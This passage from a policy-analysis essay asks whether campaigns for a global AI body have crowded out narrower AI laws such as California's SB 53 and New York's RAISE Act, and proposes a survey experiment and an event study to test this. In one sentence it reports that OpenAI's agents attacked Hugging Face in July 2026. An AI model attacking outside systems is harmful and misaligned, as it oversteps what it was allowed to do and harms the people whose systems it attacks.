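| October 2025 | California, other AI bills | Several signed, a handful vetoed; the AI Transparency Act delayed |
| November 2025 | EU AI Act, duties on high-risk systems | European Commission proposed to postpone them |
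| December 2025 | New York, RAISE Act | Signed, with lower fines than the legislature had passed |
| May 2026 | Colorado's AI law | Replaced by a weaker one |
| May to June 2026 | US order on reviewing models before release | Issued, but the reviews are voluntary |
| By mid-July 2026 | Illinois, SB 315 | Lehane asked other states to copy Illinois's requirements |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, US Congress | Introduced; not passed by the end of November |
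| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Commission gained the power to enforce them |
| 9 September 2026 | California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed |
| 10 September 2026 | California, SB 1119 | Signed |
| 30 September 2026 | California, SB 947 | Signed |

SB 53 is the best-known of these laws. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), from the California Governor's Office, described it as "commonsense guardrails". It requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. New York's RAISE Act puts similar duties on large developers. SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. SB 947 prevents employers from disciplining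 or dismissing workers based solely on a decision made by software.

Counting signatures can exaggerate how much governments achieved. Neither of California's AI audit laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, requires any company to be audited, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state from 2029 and forbids them to audit a company if a financial or business interest could impair their judgement. SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for independent verifiers. Some companies will probably pay for audits anyway, because an audit may reduce their liability if their AI causes harm.

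The laws may also become stronger. Nine days after he signed them, Governor Gavin Newsom moved some deadlines up by about a year and convened experts to suggest stricter rules. The options included verifiers inside the leading companies and a "kill switch" that the government would check.

### Why some measures failed

None of the officials and lobbyists who gave reasons for blocking or weakening these measures said that a global body would deal with the problem.

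Newsom explained his vetoes by pointing to the content of the bills. When he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks in 2024, a year before either large appeal, he objected that its standards depended on a model's size, regardless of whether anyone would use the model in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). His vetoes of October 2025, which Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) mentions, included an earlier version of SB 947 that he considered too broad. A year later he signed the new version, even though the state's chamber of commerce still complained of "overly broad definitions", according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

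Colorado rewrote its law while lawsuits challenging it were pending. New York Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law. The European Commission wanted to postpone the high-risk duties partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late.

The Business Software Alliance, a lobby group, did argue that California should not get ahead of international work. It opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 because they would create a Californian auditing regime "while national and international AI standards were still developing", in Xinhua's words. The alliance was referring to technical standards, which are a narrower measure, though its argument resembles the case for waiting for a comprehensive agreement. Newsom signed both bills anyway. The European delay also came from waiting for standards. In this record, governments and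 lobbyists cited one narrower measure as a reason to hold up another, and nobody cited a treaty.

Stated reasons are imperfect evidence of motives. A legislator who lost interest in a bill because a treaty seemed more exciting would probably not admit it, and a lobbyist will use any respectable argument against a bill. The absence of the treaty argument is still some evidence against crowding out, because opponents of these bills had a strong incentive to use it if they thought it would persuade anyone.

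### How much the record can settle

The campaigns came too late to influence several of these measures much. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and California's passed SB 53 in mid-September. When Red Lines launched about a week later, only the governors' decisions were left. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) also describes a "tumultuous year" of negotiations before SB 53. The EU had set the date for its new enforcement powers in 2024. Legislators introduced SB 813 and AB 1405 in February 2025 but didn't pass them until 2026, so the campaigns had time to affect those two.

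The record does rule out a general collapse of narrower measures. Suppose, as a simplification, that ten bills each had a 60% chance of passing without the campaigns, and that six passed. If the campaigns had cut each bill's chance to 10%, six or more would pass only about once in 7,000 tries. If they had cut it to 50%, exactly six would pass 21% of the time, nearly as often as the 25% expected with no loss. A ten-point loss across many bills would matter a great deal, but a list this short is too little evidence to detect it.

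The list is also skewed toward bills that passed, because a law that a governor signs gets more coverage than a bill that dies in committee. It leaves out bills that nobody had introduced yet, which a campaign would be most likely to crowd out.

In the fourteen weeks after the Red Lines launch in late 2025, California vetoed or delayed several measures, New York reduced its fines, the Commission proposed its postponement and President Trump ordered a challenge to state AI laws. A critic could blame these setbacks on the campaigning. By September 2026, ControlAI's campaign was larger than it had been in 2025, and legislators were introducing bills to ban superintelligence. If campaigning had caused the earlier setbacks, this later period should have been worse, but most of California's new laws came that month.

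The later period is also hard to interpret because AI security incidents raised demand for every kind of measure at once. According to Miotti in Persuasion, the American order on voluntary reviews was a response to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face in July. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reported that these events had intensified the debate over how far governments should regulate AI. Newsom signed the audit laws the day after Coxon resigned, though the legislature had already passed them.

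Politicians often responded by asking for several measures at once. In November 2026, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wanted to "rein in frontier AI labs", pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

A common cause like this can make a harmful campaign look helpful. Let $y$ be the progress of narrower measures in a given month, $C$ the amount of campaigning and $S$ the severity of recent incidents, with

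$$y = \beta C + \gamma S + \text{other causes}.$$

The campaign's own effect is $\beta$. A researcher who compares $y$ with $C$ and ignores the incidents will instead estimate $\beta + \gamma\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is how much $S$ tends to rise with each extra unit of $C$. If $\beta = -2$, $\gamma = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the estimate is $-2 + 4 = +2$. Each unit of campaigning then reduces progress on the narrower measures by two points, but the researcher will estimate that it increases progress by two points.

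### A survey experiment on three laws

An experiment can avoid this problem, because chance decides who sees the appeal and recent incidents affect every group equally. Researchers could randomly assign adults in one country to read one of four short texts:

- an appeal for a global AI body that presents national laws as the first step;
- the same appeal with no mention of national laws;
- the same appeal with a paragraph calling national laws inadequate;
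- an appeal of equal length for a global fisheries body, for the comparison group.

The first three versions match the three codes for the campaign texts. Comparing them would show whether any damage comes from the demand for a global body or from the way campaigners talk about smaller measures. Raimi's research on environmental messages suggests that the third version would do the most harm.

Everyone would then state whether they supported each of three laws: a duty to report serious AI incidents, mandatory independent audits of the most advanced models, and a ban on dismissing workers by software alone. The third is included because it has little to do with catastrophe, so an appeal about superintelligence might increase support for the other two but not for it.

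To test whether the proposals compete for attention, the researchers should also ask participants to divide ten hours of a legislator's time among the global body, the three laws and an issue unrelated to AI. Giving participants a chance to sign a real petition for one of the laws would show whether stated support leads to action. The researchers should ask about the laws again two weeks later, because an effect that fades within minutes would hardly matter to a parliament.

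With three appeals and three laws, there are nine comparisons with the fisheries group. To allow for this, the researchers could require a P value below $0.05/9$, or about 0.0056. Detecting a fall from 70% to 65% with 80% probability would then take about

$$n = \frac{(2.77 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.65 \times 0.35)}{0.05^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

people per group, or 9,200 in all. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that for theirs, so this is affordable.

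The critics would be right about public support if the appeals lowered support for the laws, particularly if the version that doesn't criticize national laws did so. To refute them, the researchers would have to show that any fall was too small to matter. If the appeals had no true effect on support for a law, a study of this size would have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of more than about 3.4 points, using a one-sided test with the usual 5% error rate. Ruling out such a fall for all three laws would be strong evidence against the critics.

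If a sweeping demand helps smaller ones, as some campaigners think, support for the smaller ones should rise. A clear fall would be evidence against this view, and so would a result that ruled out more than a trivial gain. If support fell only when the appeal called national laws inadequate, Miotti would have a reason to rewrite the paragraph that says so, but the organisers of the Red Lines call could continue much as they are.

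### An event study of texts and bills

A second study would compare what legislators and editors wrote just before and just after campaigners reached them, since a survey can't show what they do. This would be an event study, which compares the change in an outcome around a dated event with the change among people or subjects the event did not affect.

ControlAI's briefings of British lawmakers would be a good place to start. Researchers could count how often lawmakers mentioned incident reporting, audits or testing in speeches and written questions, and compare those who had been briefed with those who had not yet been. The figures below are invented.

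| Mentions per 100 lawmakers | Six months before | Six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefed | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Not yet briefed | 20 | 35 | +15 |

Mentions rose in both groups, perhaps because of an incident in the news, but the increase was smaller by five among the briefed lawmakers. The estimated effect of the briefings is therefore −5, whereas a simple count would have suggested a gain of ten.

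This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing may already care more about AI, so the researchers should check that both groups followed similar trends beforehand. ControlAI could make the comparison much stronger by sending its next invitations in random order. The researchers could then compare all the lawmakers invited early with all those invited late, whether or not they accepted.

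The launches of autumn 2025 are the most useful for studying news coverage because they came before the incidents of 2026. The October statement's effect is easier to isolate than that of the Red Lines launch, because the latter coincided with the General Assembly, where global governance is discussed every September, and came a week before Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that received a great deal of coverage. Researchers could count articles about narrower AI measures in the four weeks on either side of 22 October 2025, and compare the change with the change in coverage of a subject the campaign did not touch, such as the rules on companies that sell personal data. They should then repeat the calculation for a few hundred randomly chosen dates. If coverage often fell as much around those dates, a fall in October would be weak evidence that the statement crowded out coverage of narrower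 measures.

The researchers should also follow the bills themselves, recording committee hearings, deleted provisions and the reasons given for each change. Two people should code every text separately, because the categories are easy to confuse. For example, the Business Software Alliance's appeal to international standards should not count as an argument for waiting for a global body. A common measure of agreement is

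$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% and would agree on 45% by chance, $\kappa$ is about 0.73, which most researchers would accept.

The critics' case would be much stronger if briefed lawmakers' mentions of narrower measures fell relative to the comparison groups and fewer hearings or weaker bills followed, especially if some lawmakers cited the proposed treaty as their reason. It would be weaker if mentions and hearings held steady or rose relative to those groups, with a margin of error small enough to rule out a serious loss. Advocates who claim that their campaigns crowd in narrower measures would need to show a relative rise, because steady numbers would suggest only that the campaigns do no harm.
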